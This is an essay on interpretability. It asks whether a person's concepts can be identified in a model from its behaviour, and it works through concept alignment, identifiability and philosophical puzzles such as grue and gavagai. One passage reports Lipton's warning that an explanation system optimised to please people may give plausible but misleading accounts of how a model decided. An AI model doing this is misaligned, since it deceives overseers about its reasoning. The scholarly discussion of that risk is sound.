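# Interpretability as a Human-Centred Property: Can Human Concepts Be Identified from Model Behaviour Alone?

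## What is the question, and what does it rest on?

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it gives the outputs it gives. In much of this work, a researcher finds something inside a model, names it after a concept such as "striped" or "red", and uses the name to explain the model's outputs. The explanation depends on the name being accurate, which is hard to check. In an example from *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023), an image classifier labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive". It may be responding to the car, the colour or the sporty shape. A saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the output, cannot show which, because the pixels of the car are also the red pixels and the sporty ones. Someone who has only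 the label and the map therefore cannot predict what the classifier will do with a red bicycle or a grey sports car.

According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), pixel maps give the "where" and leave people to guess the "what", and these guesses can be poor. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks to classify pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, some of which had the wrong word. To find out whether each network had learned to use the picture, the caption or both, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions and checked whether accuracy held up. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. Participants correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and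 were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In a user study by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, saliency maps helped participants learn some of the image features to which a network was sensitive, but gave very limited help in predicting its output on new images. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still list the missing link between pixels and meaningful concepts as a weakness of many visual explanation methods.

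The question is whether anyone can find a person's concept, such as "red", in a model by watching what the model does, without evidence about the person meant to understand it. The answer depends on what "red" refers to and what counts as watching.

### Four things called "red"

A classifier turns each image into a long list of numbers, called its representation of the image, and computes its output from that list. A feature is a part of the representation that someone proposes as a unit of meaning, such as a single neuron or a direction (a weighted sum over many neurons). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" in a purely geometric sense and leave what it means to be established by further evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), however, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, reserve the word for structures that track a concept and influence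 its expression. The geometric sense is safer because whether a feature means anything to a person is in dispute.

Generative factors are the variables outside the model that produced the image, such as paint, lighting and camera angle. Human concepts are the distinctions that a given person can draw and name. Marconato and colleagues show how much the two can differ. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them. Nearly everyone understands "redness", although on their account it plays no causal part in how the apple looks. A colour-blind viewer cannot distinguish some wavelengths that helped to cause the image. Concepts also vary with training. "Intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines a surface of the body) may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to the patient. A model could therefore capture every factor behind an image and still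 have no feature that a particular person can name.

Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a function $g: E_m \to E_h$ that translates the model's space into the human one. The model's states lie in $E_m$, and people work in $E_h$, whose axes are an unknown set of human concepts. Concept alignment holds when $g$ lets a person apply names to the model's features without changing what the names mean. Observing a model gives evidence about $E_m$, but it can give evidence about $E_h$ only if something else connects the two spaces, such as a common world that shapes both.

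### Three grades of evidence

In the strict sense, "behaviour alone" means a record of inputs and the model's outputs for them. Barez and colleagues write this as pairs $(x, f(x))$ for inputs $x$ from a finite test set, with the model $f$ as a black box. A richer record adds the internal activations, the numbers the model computed on the way to each output. Interventions, where someone changes the input or the activations and observes the effect on the output, provide still richer evidence.

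If every red object in the record is a sports car, the outputs fit "red" and "sports car" equally well. A neuron may activate strongly on every one of these photographs, but it could be responding to either property. If we repaint the car grey and run the classifier again, the two hypotheses predict different labels. Kim and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they removed the captions.

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is refusal, the tendency of a language model to decline harmful requests:

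- If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer need not produce the refusal, because something earlier in the network might drive both.
- If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does affect refusal under the tested conditions. Other pathways may do so as well, and the effect may vanish on new kinds of prompt.
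- A counterfactual claim concerns one case: given a prompt on which the model complied with a harmful request, what change to the activations would have made it refuse?

Outputs and activations both sit on the bottom rung of this ladder when researchers only observe them. Recording activations adds data, but not a different kind of evidence. Researchers do not always distinguish between the rungs. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half were worded in a way that could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The rung also matters for the main question, because a concept that nobody can recover from outputs alone may still be recoverable with interventions.

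### Identifiability

Knowing only that $a + b = 10$ is not enough to determine the numbers $a$ and $b$. If we also know that $a - b = 2$, then $a = 6$ and $b = 4$.

A quantity is identifiable when the available evidence and assumptions determine its value. If we know only that $a$ and $b$ sum to 10, every pair of the form $(t, 10 - t)$ remains possible. This set of candidates that fit the evidence equally well is called an equivalence class, and measuring the sum again does not shrink it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns safety tests for language models, makes the general point that if different hypotheses produce identical observations, even infinite data of the same kind cannot separate them. The sum does identify the average of $a$ and $b$, since it is 5 for every pair in the class, but it does not identify either number.

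Concepts therefore don't need a unique answer, but it matters which candidates remain in the class. For example, a classifier might have the score $3r + c$, where $r$ is 1 for red objects and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is 1 for cars and 0 otherwise. If we reorder the features, or multiply $r$ by ten and divide its weight by ten, a person can still attach "red" to one feature and "car" to the other. Marconato and colleagues therefore treat reordering and rescaling as changes that preserve meaning. Mixing the features doesn't preserve meaning in this way. A second classifier could use the mixed features $u = r + c$ and $v = r - c$, with the score $2u + v$.

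| Object | $r$ (red) | $c$ (car) | $u = r + c$ | $v = r - c$ | $3r + c$ | $2u + v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Red bicycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| White car | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| White bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores agree for every object. But $u$ is 1 for both a red bicycle and a white car, so neither "red" nor "car" is the right name for it. When unintended concepts like these still give the correct labels in training, researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

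This problem is harder than the sports car example, where a photograph of a red bicycle would have helped. Here the two classifiers compute the same function, so no set of photographs can distinguish them by their outputs. More varied inputs can show what a model responds to, but not the units in which it computes.

Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem in the internal representations of autoencoders, networks that encode an input as a set of numbers and then decode those numbers to reconstruct the input. Adding any invertible transformation after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. One solution may therefore have separate components for speech and music while another, equally good by the training objective, blends them. How much of this ambiguity a user can tolerate depends on the task. By their account, sorting inputs into two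 classes still works after any invertible affine transformation (a linear mix plus a shift), whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering the individual components.

### Where the concepts come from

Researchers obtain named concepts either by building them into a model or by looking for them after training.

A concept-based model first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts. In the best-known kind, the concept bottleneck model, a neural network maps pixels to concepts such as "red" or "dog", and a second stage, often a linear layer, maps the concepts to the label. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) explains that developers typically train the first stage on examples that people have annotated, so that the concepts mean what people intend. But someone must choose the concepts in advance,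 and the model is less accurate if the list omits something the task needs.

Explainers applied after training leave the model unchanged. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations. A high score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it.

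A concept activation vector, the device that Kim and colleagues introduced, goes a step further. To build one for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations they produce at some layer. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary points towards "striped". If $f(a)$ is the network's score for "zebra" given activations $a$, the sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

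$$S = \nabla f(a) \cdot v,$$

which is positive when a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The share of zebra pictures with a positive $S$ then measures how much the concept matters to the class. Since any pile of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

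A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations $a$ as a combination $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ form a large dictionary of directions and $z$ holds the strength of each. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|a - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, so only a few features are active for any one input. Sparsity rules out some solutions but still leaves more than one. Barez and colleagues report that dictionaries trained with different random seeds often share fewer than half their features.

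Each of these methods relies on people. Annotators label the concepts for a bottleneck model or a probe, and an analyst picks the pictures of striped things. With a sparse autoencoder, people contribute at the end, when someone looks at the inputs that most activate a feature and names it, or has this done by a language model that learned its vocabulary from human writing.

### Acting on a name

A wrong name for a concept vector does the most damage when someone acts on it. Kim and colleagues applied their method to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced form). The model often graded mild cases, level 1, as level 2. The concept scores suggested that this was because the model was sensitive, at level 1, to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. The doctor who reviewed this said she would like to tell the model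 to give that sign less weight at level 1. Her request makes sense if the vector represents only the aneurysms, but if it also carries information about, say, image brightness, reducing its weight would change diagnoses in ways that neither she nor the developers intended.

Concept bottleneck models offer this sort of correction by design. If a bird classifier records a yellow breast where the bird has a red one, an ornithologist can overwrite the entry, and the species prediction may change. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) tested six such models trained on a standard set of bird photographs. Five of them predicted the annotated attributes with 95–96% accuracy. On synthetic images that swap one attribute of a bird for another, all six detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is below chance. Alshami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise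 a fixed list of attributes for each class. If so, "red breast" in such a model means something closer to "looks like a species that usually has a red breast". The two meanings match on ordinary photographs but differ when a bird is unusual for its species, which is when an expert's correction would be most useful.

A concept that works in one setting may fail in another, which matters even to a pragmatist who only asks that concepts work. Joshi and colleagues grant that there is remarkable evidence of usefulness: concepts extracted from a model have helped chess grandmasters improve, and adding a suitable vector to a language model's activations can make it refuse. They say this might be enough for exploration. But they also report that, outside the original test conditions, edits to a model's knowledge revert when a question is paraphrased, and probes fail when the data shift. Users who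 know which alternatives the evidence has excluded can tell in advance which assumption to check, instead of being surprised by such failures.

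## What makes a representation interpretable to a person?

Before we can judge whether evidence identifies a human concept in a model, we need to know what counts as finding one, and researchers disagree about this. Some treat interpretability as a property of the model, like its size. Others treat it as a relation between a representation and a person, or say that it also depends on what the person is trying to do. If it were a property of the model alone, an engineer could establish it by inspecting the model, without any evidence about people.

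### Simplicity

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and tried to distinguish its meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

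Both ideas favour small models with few active parts. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe how researchers commonly declare some class of models, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, to be interpretable and then optimise within that class. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, criticises reviews of the field for blurring the difference between designing an interpretable model and explaining a black box. The word "designing" is consistent with interpretability being a property that an engineer can build into a model.

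This view has some merit. People differ in training and patience, but Lipton points out that, given the limits of human cognition, the meaning of "reasonable time" can vary by only a few orders of magnitude. Nobody will trace a network with a billion weights by hand, so for very large models, differences between people hardly matter.

Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a deep tree or a linear model with many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. An advocate of simplicity can accept this and judge a model by how many parts it has rather than by its type. But people can misread even a small model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because people at high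 risk are more likely to get vaccinated. A reader who takes that single number for the effect of the vaccine will be wrong.

A thought experiment in *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) is a stronger objection to the idea that simplicity alone makes a representation interpretable. A system predicts traffic jams from street camera images, and its rule for one junction is linear and very simple: activity in a certain set of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels show the turn-off onto a main road that leads to the junction, a traffic engineer can see why the rule works and can ask whether it will still work when roadworks divert cars around the junction. If the pixels are instead scattered over several cameras and correspond to nothing that anyone has a concept for, the rule is just as simple but isn't interpretable, and the engineer can do nothing with it.

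### Understanding

The two rules differ in whether the pixels match something the engineer already has in mind. Many definitions of interpretability therefore mention a person. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as the ability to explain a system to people in terms they can understand, and *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* requires that the relevant stakeholders can understand the system. Under these definitions, sparsity is a proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such proxies once experiments with people have validated them, but they ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (stored examples that the model compares with new inputs). They expect the answer to vary with the user's expertise.

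Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that whether a network is explainable doesn't depend on the audience. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. We can explain any of its outputs by listing the numbers that encode the image, the weight of every node and connection, and the rule that the image goes to the most probable class. The label follows from these by deduction. This is a valid explanation in a sense that philosophers of science have used since the 1940s, and adding more layers would only make it harder to understand, not less valid. Understanding differs from person to person, so the network's engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist can't. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand, so whether an interpretation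 succeeds does depend on the audience.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature such as sparsity captures them. Replacing the word with "understandable" doesn't help much. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists some things a person might be supposed to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. Understanding one of these doesn't guarantee understanding the others. When we ask people why they gave a certain answer, for example, we want their reasons, not an account of which neurons fired. Krishnan advises directly pursuing the goals for which people want interpretability, such as justification or non-discrimination, because some of them may not require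 an interpretation.

Erasmus and colleagues grant that there may be other routes to those goals, but they don't think this is a reason to give up on a definition. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept. The objection seems to succeed against any definition that stops at the word "understandable", but it has less force against one that specifies what the person should be able to do.

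### Purpose

Nyrup and Robinson define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purpose at hand. If Mo says that he understands his fridge, he may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says that he doesn't understand it. He knows as much as before, but his purpose is now to repair the fridge.

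Medical cases suggest that this is how people use the word in practice. Nyrup and Robinson cite a team that built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians were not interested in an interpretation of what had caused the sepsis, since the treatment was the same regardless, but they wanted to know what data the model used and how the developers had validated it. Another model predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness, using a linear function of nine inputs that include activity in brain areas neuroscientists already study. Nyrup and Robinson judge it highly explainable to researchers who want to relate it to other work on these areas, but refuse to call it explainable without naming an audience and a purpose.

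An obvious worry is that anything might count as a good explanation for some purpose. Nyrup and Robinson consider a system that predicts a patient will not wake from a coma, and relatives who ask why. If the relatives believe in astrology, and the only aim is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, then an account of the stars' positions is a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that coherence is rarely the only aim, that astrology fails once accuracy is also an aim, and that critics can still object to the choice of aim on ethical grounds.

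The reply works, but it shows that a purpose can't replace a correct match between names and features. A false name, however comforting, doesn't help someone who wants to predict what a model will do, correct its mistakes or check it for discrimination. The purpose determines which concepts have to match and how closely. The match, which Nyrup and Robinson call a semantic mapping, is still a relation between a representation and a person, and they describe it only informally.

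### Two observers of one picture

Marconato and colleagues give this relation a mathematical form. In their model, a machine and a person look at the same picture:

1. The world has generative factors $G = (G_1, \dots, G_n)$, which cause the picture $X$. Hidden common causes $C$ can make the factors correlate. For example, a photographer who likes red sports cars makes "red" and "sporty" occur together.
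2. The machine computes a representation $M = (M_1, \dots, M_k)$ from the picture.
3. The person forms concepts $H = (H_1, \dots, H_\ell)$ from the same picture, and has names for them.

$H$ can differ from $G$, as with the colour-blind viewer and the ripe apple. Marconato and colleagues therefore criticise GlanceNets, a family of concept-based models from their own earlier work, for aiming to recover $G$ when a person needs features that match $H$.

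In this setup, $M$ and $H$ are related only because both depend on $X$. If we average over the pictures that go with each state $h$ of the person's concepts, we get a map $\alpha$ from human concepts to machine features, given by the distribution $p(M \mid h)$. Interpretability depends on the properties of this map. A log of the model's inputs, activations and outputs contains $X$ and $M$ but not $H$. To compute $\alpha$, we also need values of $H$, which have to come either from people annotating the pictures or from assumptions about how people see the world.

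### Turning the knobs

Marconato and colleagues use a game of name transfer to explain what a good map looks like. A person has a knob for each concept and a display that shows the machine's features. Turning the "size" knob changes the size of the object in the picture. If the person can work out which feature on the display corresponds to that knob, they can name the feature "size". In practice, researchers approximate the game by collecting or constructing annotated inputs and looking for features that match the annotations.

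Turning a knob is an intervention. The notation $do(H_i \leftarrow h)$ means that someone sets concept $i$ to the value $h$, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. In the simplest case, each of the person's concepts is also one of the factors in the world, and each knob turns without moving the others. A representation is then aligned with the person's concepts if every feature that needs a name has the form

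$$M_j = \mu_j(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j).$$

Here $\pi(j)$ picks out the concept that feature $j$ follows, $N_j$ is independent noise, and every concept in play has at least one feature. Two conditions apply:

- **One concept per feature.** As long as $H_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $M_j$ doesn't change, whatever anyone does to the other concepts or to factors that the person has no concept for.
- **Monotonicity.** As $H_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average of $M_j$ over the noise always rises or always falls.

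There is a standard way to measure violations of the first condition. Let $R$ stand for all the other factors, and let $d$ be a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For concept $i$ and feature $j$, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\max_{r}\, d\big(p(M_j \mid do(H_i \leftarrow h)),\; p(M_j \mid do(H_i \leftarrow h, R \leftarrow r))\big)\Big].$$

The score measures the most that changing everything else can disturb the feature while the concept is held fixed, averaged over values of the concept. It is zero if nothing else can affect the feature once the concept is fixed. A representation is disentangled if each feature has some concept for which the score is zero, and Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the first condition. Several features may follow the same concept, like a length in both centimetres and inches. But no feature may carry information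 about anything other than its concept, so aligned features are also free of concept leakage.

Disentanglement alone does not make a feature interpretable. For example, suppose a model's inputs are circles of sizes 1 to 4, each blue or red, and consider three features it might compute.

| Size | Ordered feature | Shuffled feature | Mixed feature, blue circle | Mixed feature, red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
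| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

The mixed feature fails the first condition, because a reading of 20 can mean either a blue circle of size 2 or a red circle of size 1. The ordered feature meets both conditions, and "size" is a good name for it.

The shuffled feature is disentangled because its reading depends only on the circle's size, not its colour. It also preserves all the information about size, since each size has its own reading. But as the person turns the knob from 1 to 4, the display goes from 30 to 10 to 40 to 20. Someone who has seen only the first two readings would expect the third to be even lower. Suppose that a classifier labels a circle "positive" when this feature is at least 30. A person who has named the feature "size" will think the classifier labels large circles positive, when it actually labels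 sizes 1 and 3 that way.

There are 24 ways to assign these four readings to the four sizes, and all of them are disentangled. Only two, the increasing and decreasing orders, are also monotonic. With ten readings and ten sizes, only two of the 3,628,800 possible assignments are monotonic.

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity is a cautious requirement. It excludes some features that people could easily name. For example, a feature that is active only for sizes 2 and 3 isn't monotonic in size, but "medium-sized" describes it well. We could add "medium-sized" to the person's vocabulary, but it wouldn't vary independently of size, because nobody can change a circle from medium to large without changing its size.

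The second condition also affects how to measure concept alignment. Most measures of disentanglement ignore the order of the values, so they would give the shuffled feature a perfect score. A linear version of the DCI score takes order into account. It fits a linear regression that predicts the annotated concepts from the features, and checks that each feature helps to predict only one concept. The shuffled feature would score badly because its correlation with size is exactly zero. But the linear score also penalises a feature with the readings 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, even though that feature is monotonic and its name is accurate. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend testing the first condition with interventions and the second with a rank correlation between how far the knob moves and how far the features move. All of these tests require values for the person's concepts.

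### Concepts that belong together

A feature can break the first condition without confusing anyone. Suppose a person thinks of an object's position as how far across and how far up it is, while the model stores its distance and angle from the origin. An object 3 units across and 4 up has a distance of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. If the person slides it sideways until it is directly above the origin, the distance falls to 4 and the angle rises to 90 degrees, so changing one concept changes both features. Neither feature matches either concept on its own, but the features match the concepts as a pair, and "position" is a good name for that pair.

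To allow for such cases, Marconato and colleagues divide the concepts and the features into blocks. In block-wise concept alignment, each block of features depends on only one block of concepts, but its features can mix the concepts in that block in any way. This also covers unordered categories, such as a choice between three colours, which models often represent with one feature per colour.

A block has no single direction in which to increase, so monotonicity can't be required of it. Marconato and colleagues instead require the map within each block to be invertible on average and simple enough for the person to anticipate its effects. Rotating the coordinates and then rescaling them would qualify. A conformal map, which can bend the plane as long as it preserves angles, is invertible but may be too hard to follow. The choice of blocks also matters. If "nose shape" and "sky colour" shared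 a block, changing one could change the features for the other, and the person would struggle to name any of the features. Marconato and colleagues consider it a psychological question which concepts are compatible enough to share a block.

Cause and effect may also connect knobs. Heating a piece of steel from 20°C to 800°C makes it glow red, so the temperature knob turns the colour knob too. Anyone who knows this would not call a feature "temperature" unless it had a similar effect on the feature for colour. Suppose a model has one feature for the temperature in Celsius, one for the temperature in Fahrenheit and one for the colour. Heating the steel should change the temperature features to 800 and 1,472 and the colour feature to red. Painting the cold steel red should change only the colour feature. If someone heats the steel while somehow holding its colour fixed, only the temperature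 features should change.

Block-wise concept alignment is enough to produce this pattern. Heat and colour are linked in the world, and the features reproduce that link if each follows its own concept.

This holds only for changes that someone makes in the world. Suppose that nothing inside the machine connects its temperature feature to its colour feature. If an engineer edits the activations to raise the temperature, the colour feature will stay "grey", although both features have the right names. Edits inside the machine will have the effects that the person expects only if its causal structure matches the person's. Marconato and colleagues formalise this further requirement as a causal abstraction. It matters for concept bottleneck models because an expert who overwrites a concept in one is making this kind of edit.

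### How close the match has to be

Even perfect concept alignment does not guarantee that a person will understand an explanation. They may be inattentive or confused, or the explanation may contain more information than they can take in. Marconato and colleagues treat designing good presentations as a separate problem, but they claim that misaligned concepts can severely hamper communication however good the presentation is.

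A representation can be interpretable without matching human concepts perfectly. People communicate without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so small differences between a person's "red" and a machine's are unlikely to do much harm. The concepts also need to match only for the things the explanations mention. If a model sorts apples into ripe and unripe, its colour feature has to match the human concept for the colours of apples, but not for blue. How much mismatch is tolerable depends on the application, so interpretability still depends partly on purpose under the relational account.

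A match that covers only the colours of apples is safe as long as the model sees only apples. But if someone reuses the feature to sort plums, the name "colour" will suggest that it also matches the colours of plums, which nobody has checked.

### Concept alignment and faithfulness

Many explanations use concepts that an explainer extracts from the representation $M$ after training, rather than the model's own features. Marconato and colleagues write this set of extracted concepts as $\hat{H}$. Such an explanation can fail separately on concept alignment, which is a property of the map from the person's concepts $H$ to $\hat{H}$, and on faithfulness, which is a property of the map from $M$ to $\hat{H}$.

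Suppose a classifier computes with $u = r + c$ and $v = r - c$, where $r$ stands for "red" and $c$ for "car". An explanation that reports $u$ and $v$ is faithful, since the classifier uses these numbers, but neither has a name that a person would recognise. An explainer can recover $r = (u + v)/2$ and $c = (u - v)/2$ and report "red" and "car" without losing anything. The explanation is then both faithful and aligned with the person's concepts. If the classifier also uses a third feature, for which the explainer has no concept, the explainer's "red" and "car" still mean what people think they mean, but an explanation in those terms leaves out part of what produced the label.

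Lipton describes a system in which one model learns to choose actions in a game and a second learns to explain them in words by imitating explanations that human players gave. The explanations use human vocabulary, but however plausible they are, they may not describe how the first model chose. Lipton warns that optimising explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones. He compares this to admissions decisions that officials attribute to "leadership" or "originality" when these words disguise racial or gender discrimination. A purely relational test, which checks only whether the person understands the explanation, would not detect that it was misleading.

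Marconato and colleagues treat an invertible map from $M$ to $\hat{H}$ as a solid basis for faithfulness because it loses no information, but learning such a map can take many annotated examples. If a person has $\ell$ independent yes-or-no concepts and the machine's features contain the same information in scrambled form, finding the right translation may take up to $2^\ell$ examples. If the features already match the concepts one to one, the number grows only in proportion to $\ell$, because changing each concept once shows which feature corresponds to it. For 20 concepts, the scrambled case may take about a million examples and the matched case a few dozen. Scrambling therefore makes a model harder to explain faithfully, as well as making its features harder to name.

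### Interpretability as a set of symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers can't derive design rules from informal definitions of interpretability, and they want a definition that makes this possible. They propose four symmetries and count a model as interpretable to a user only if it has all of them. A symmetry here is a property that stays the same under some transformation, such as a translation from the model's terms into the user's.

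*Inference equivariance* requires that the user can predict the model's outputs. In the paper's example, a translation turns a model's two binary inputs into "the digit is one" and "the digit is red", and an output of 1 into "the digit is even". Given the inputs (0, 0), the model outputs 1. The user reads these inputs as "not one, not red" and, using their own mental model, also predicts "even". For every input, translating the model's output must give the same answer as translating the input and then applying the user's mental model.

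Barbiero and colleagues regard this as essential but insufficient. A user can predict outputs correctly even when the vocabulary is absurd. For example, if we rename the first input "the digit is striped", the user can adopt the rule "if it isn't striped, it's even" and predict just as well, provided that they get the inputs from the translation and never look at the picture.

*Information invariance* addresses the number of inputs on which a user's predictions would have to be checked. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, or about $10^{30}$, which is too many to check. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require a compressed representation $Z$ that keeps everything in the input $X$ that is relevant to the output $Y$. Formally, $I(Y; X \mid Z) = 0$, which means that once $Z$ is known, $X$ provides no further information about $Y$. If $Z$ consists of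 ten yes-or-no variables, there are 1,024 cases to check.

*Concept-closure invariance* is meant to exclude absurd names. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where the set of objects contains everything that fits all the descriptions, and the set of descriptions contains every description that fits all the objects. A translation is sound if it preserves these pairings. Translating "black" into French as "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" ("one") is not.

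This condition serves the same purpose as name transfer, but it depends on which objects are in the collection. If every red thing in the collection is a sports car and every sports car is red, then "red" and "sports car" apply to the same objects, and a translation that swaps them counts as sound. Marconato and colleagues avoid this problem in principle, because the person in their account can change the colour without changing the shape. Barbiero and colleagues also say that concept bottleneck models satisfy the condition by construction, because developers force them to use concepts from the user's vocabulary. That seems too generous, since the bird classifiers that Alshami and colleagues tested used such a vocabulary and still failed to detect when a bird's attributes changed.

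*Structural invariance* concerns the step from concepts to output, about which Marconato and colleagues say much less. A researcher used to quadratic relations can follow a model whose output depends on the square of a concept, but a student who can reason only about linear relations cannot, even if the student knows exactly what the concept means. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that properties such as linearity and sparsity are choices that suit particular users, rather than basic principles of interpretability. This gives simplicity a place in the relational account. They draw strict consequences, disqualifying both sparse autoencoders and concept-based models that use an unrestricted neural network to get from concepts to labels.

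Barbiero and colleagues expect the objection that interpretability varies too much between users and tasks to have a universal mathematical definition. They answer that three of their four symmetries already refer to the user, so a model can count as interpretable for one person and not for another under the same definition. But applying the definition requires a description of the user, which they assume is given. The definition specifies what it means for a model to suit a student who thinks in linear terms, but psychologists would have to find out whether a given student thinks that way. Similarly, Marconato and colleagues require maps that a person can anticipate, and suggest user studies to find out which maps those are.

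## Can behaviour settle what a concept means?

Philosophers argued about whether behaviour can settle what a concept means long before anyone asked this about neural networks. They usually considered a speaker whose words nobody can translate yet, or a pupil who seems to have learned a rule. Some concluded that the behaviour observed so far fits several concepts, in which case another test might help. Others concluded that everything a person would do, under every possible test, fits several concepts equally well.

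Classifiers can have either problem. Nelson Goodman's "grue" and Saul Kripke's "quus" are like the red sports cars, where testing the classifier on one repainted car can show which concept it learned. The arguments of W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam are like the mixed features $r + c$ and $r - c$, because no photograph can show whether a classifier uses them.

### Too little evidence

Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". A child who has always used the word "green" correctly might mean grue by it. If we show the child a newly discovered emerald in 2050, the answer will distinguish these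 two meanings, but it won't distinguish green from a version of grue with a later date.

Kripke's example, from his reading of Wittgenstein in the early 1980s, concerns arithmetic. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

We can ask the person what 68 plus 57 is. An answer of 125 excludes this rule, but not a rule that differs from addition only for larger numbers.

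As a puzzle about evidence, quus therefore belongs with grue, because the rival rules predict different answers somewhere. But Kripke also asked what fact about the person makes it true that they mean addition, and he didn't accept that their dispositions do. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives one reason for doubt. Faced with very large numbers, the person might neither add nor quadd, but give up and complain that the problem is too hard. People also make mistakes, and a rule read straight off their dispositions would include the mistakes.

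### Gavagai

In 1960, Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist notes "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and records whether the speaker agrees. At first the linguist also has to guess which words mean "yes" and "no", perhaps by repeating people's own remarks back to them and seeing which reply is more common.

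Quine doesn't limit the linguist to conversations that have taken place. The evidence includes every stimulus that would prompt the speaker to agree to "Gavagai?" and every stimulus that would prompt the speaker to disagree. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The speaker would agree to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?".
2. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear that is still on the animal. So is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life. The speaker's agreement fits all three translations.
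3. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.
4. The linguist could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the question uses a local expression for "is the same as", which the linguist also has to translate.
5. A different translation of that expression can make up for a different translation of "gavagai".

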